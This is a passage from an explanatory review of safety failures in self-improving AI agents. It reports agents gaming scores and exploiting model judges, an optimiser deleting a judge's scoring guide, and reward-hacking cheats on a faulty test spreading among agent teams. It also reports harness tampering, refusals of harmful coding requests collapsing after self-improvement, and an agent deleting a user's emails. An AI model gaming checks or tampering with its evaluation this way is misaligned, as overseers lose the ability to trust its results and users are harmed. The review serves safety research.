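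A system that selected on the score alone would have chosen agent 114. The archive had also kept agent 96 and a record of every code change, so people could compare the two agents and choose the one that had not gamed the score. The archive therefore helps with oversight as well as with finding better designs. But it also kept agent 114, and the DGM's rule for choosing parents favours high scorers.

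Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits. They confined self-improvement to coding benchmarks and the agents' own Python code, and monitored the changes. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but warn that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety and robustness, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They suggest including those properties in the evaluation as one remedy. In their own experiment, which evaluated one kind of reliability, the agent with the top score had not become more reliable.

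### When a model does the scoring

A model judge gives a search more to exploit because its verdicts depend on wording as well as substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems in which one model rewrites instructions and another scores the results. The ten test suites covered contracts, legal compliance and code quality, with 9 to 100 cases each.

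In one suite, the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects. The rewritten instructions had only made it use vocabulary that the judge favoured. In another suite, agents scored 47 out of 47 when they could access stored answers, but only 32 out of 47 (68.1%) once Wahi cut off access. CoMAS agents that learned to approve every solution had found a similar shortcut, and a judge of research proposals that barely agrees with experts would be even easier to exploit.

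A self-improving system can game its score without any part of it intending to. In an early prototype, the optimiser deleted a judge's entire scoring guide. The judge's replies then lacked the expected ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Human ratings happened to be closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the change.

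Wahi tried to repair the code-quality judge by rewriting its guide over four rounds, but its exact agreement with the reference scores stayed at or below the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraints on a judge work better than advice, but the gain over the starting version is three repositories out of 54, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

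Wahi's current system keeps a model reviewer but lets fixed checks overrule it. It retests each approved change and undoes any that lowers the pass rate. It also includes cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score signals a problem. Over about 50 iterations, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

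The best evidence that the remaining gains are real comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for the search and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, though the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. Wahi used a single model family, mostly single runs, and internal systems that outsiders can't rerun. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but not of how common they are.

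### Losing what the score leaves out

Safety can also decline when an accurate score doesn't measure it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on requests for harmful code before and after self-improvement. In one experiment, AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better HumanEval workflow. In another, the coding agent SE-Agent saved strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks, which were then included in its prompt. The last column shows the result after the researchers added a short corrective instruction.

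| System | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| SE-Agent | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

AFlow's final workflow, which looks harmless, generates three answers and uses an ensemble step to choose one. If a single call refuses 36.3% of the time, three independent calls all refuse only 4.8% of the time, so an ensemble step that always preferred an answer to a refusal would produce almost the whole drop in refusals. Refusals of the same request are probably not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, extra attempts raise the chance of getting harmful code just as they raise the chance of getting correct code.

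Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. When models trained on tasks they set themselves, their safety scores fell gradually over 200 steps. A simulated customer-service agent that learned from memory stayed safe for dozens of rounds, then changed abruptly around round 60. It had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Occasional safety tests could easily miss a change like this.

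*SEABench* (2026), a later benchmark, criticises this kind of before-and-after comparison because it can't show whether a failure came from self-improvement, chance or another cause. For example, any long passage about coding in the prompt might have made SE-Agent less likely to refuse. A control group with unrelated notes of the same length would help to test that.

Reward hacking can fall during self-improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. During an eight-day run, the agent's rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The agents worked from one set of scores, but the system used hidden scores to decide which agents to keep, so an exploit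 that raised only the visible scores would not have helped an agent get selected. This plausibly explains the fall, but the before-and-after rates don't isolate the effect of hidden scoring.

### How a cheat spreads through a group

Agents that share their work can also pick up exploits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule to make the faulty test pass.

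Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two groups may have differed in other ways, since cheating is probably more likely on some problems than on others. In a cleaner comparison, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

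| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

In teams, Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, far more often than when it worked alone. Vaid traced the higher rate in teams to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, never copied it and reported the faulty test every time.

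In the other models, agents converged on a bad strategy although their weights stayed fixed and no search selected among them. Only programs that cheated could be labelled accepted, because every correct program failed the faulty test. Cheating therefore looked like the approach that worked in the shared record, and each agent that copied it could add another accepted example. In the first experiment, the agents that cheated wrote their own code, so comparing their programs might have shown plenty of variety even though they had all adopted the same strategy.

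Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. A model reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it had marked the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and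 32%. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or training data, as they could in a self-improving system.

### Whether variety makes a system safer

One side of the dispute holds that using different agents and changing the evaluators makes a shared exploit less likely. Suppose a reviewer misses an exploit 20% of the time. Three reviewers with independent errors would all miss it only 0.8% of the time, but three copies that miss the same exploits would still all miss it 20% of the time. Replacing an evaluator can also remove the advantage of an exploit that worked only on the old one.

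The difference between Claude and the other models in Vaid's experiments supports part of this argument, since a model that refuses to copy cheating can stop it from spreading. But cheating spread through every OpenAI model tested and both open models, so mixing models helps only if some of them resist copying. A designer also cannot assume which model will resist. Vaid points to another study in which an earlier Claude model copied exploits from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

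The Red Queen Gödel Machine provides more direct evidence for changing evaluators. Replacing its reviewer kept the score informative, whereas a fixed reviewer came to accept everything. This benefit depended on using human decisions to choose the replacements, so changing the reviewer without those decisions might not have had the same effect.

The opposing side holds that systems built to surprise people are harder to predict and check. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, attribute this to indirect incentives. Designers of an ordinary search turn their aim fairly directly into a score, while designers of an open-ended search set conditions that they hope will produce something valuable. Selection for survival and reproduction happened to produce human intelligence in a similar way. The resulting agents in an open-ended search may develop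 their own aims, which can differ from both the incentives and what the designers wanted.

Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed examples from biology on whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process. Cane toads released in Australia to control a pest damaged the ecosystem and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments, such as splitting one run into several copies to see how far they diverge, but report none.

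Some readers conclude that a narrow objective is partly a safeguard. Ecoffet and colleagues do not say this, and they discuss the danger of a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong objective. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this view. It argues that a fixed reward makes a system more predictable, because high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour, whereas open-ended systems lack such a "stabilizing objective". Using the definition of open-endedness from Hughes and colleagues, the paper shows that an observer who stops learning will always face later outputs that are harder to predict. A safety check may therefore not cover what the system does later.

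This is a good argument against certifying an open-ended system only once. It is weaker against continuous monitoring, since the same definition requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting later outputs. Unpredictable outputs also need not be harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment. They support their case partly with an incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. That agent was carrying out an ordinary task, so the incident is weak evidence about the effects of seeking novelty.

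An audit of published runs allows a rough comparison between narrower and broader systems. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a model to look for changes that compromised how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its versions.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding |
|---|---|
| AFlow | 18.3% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| *Hyperagents* | 73.6% |
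| ADAS | 84.6% |

AFlow, which makes one small change at a time, had findings in the smallest share of iterations. *Hyperagents*, which lets agents edit more of the system than the DGM does, had findings in a larger share of iterations than the DGM, but the DGM averaged more findings per iteration (1.18 against 0.94). ADAS had findings in the largest share, although it searches over workflows as AFlow does. A change can count as a finding regardless of its intent or whether it raised the score, so a finding need not be reward hacking. Larger changes also give the auditor more to flag. When the researchers tested the auditor on planted edits, it missed about a quarter of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

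Neither variety nor a narrow objective can guarantee a perfect check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if proposed changes can depend on the program's own verdict. For example, if a change behaves badly when the check would approve it and well when the check would reject it, either verdict is wrong. Most changes in practice are not like this, and a designer can still avoid bad changes by rejecting more good ones. But the result holds even when the check measures the true goal, so a better metric would not remove the limit.

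A "narrow objective" can also mean either limits on what a system can do or limits on what its score measures, and the two affect safety differently. The DGM's sandbox limits what the system can do, which reduces the damage from any mistake. A narrow score can cause damage, as it may have done when AFlow improved a coding workflow and refusals fell. A sandbox could also be used with a broad score that includes safety, or with an open-ended search.
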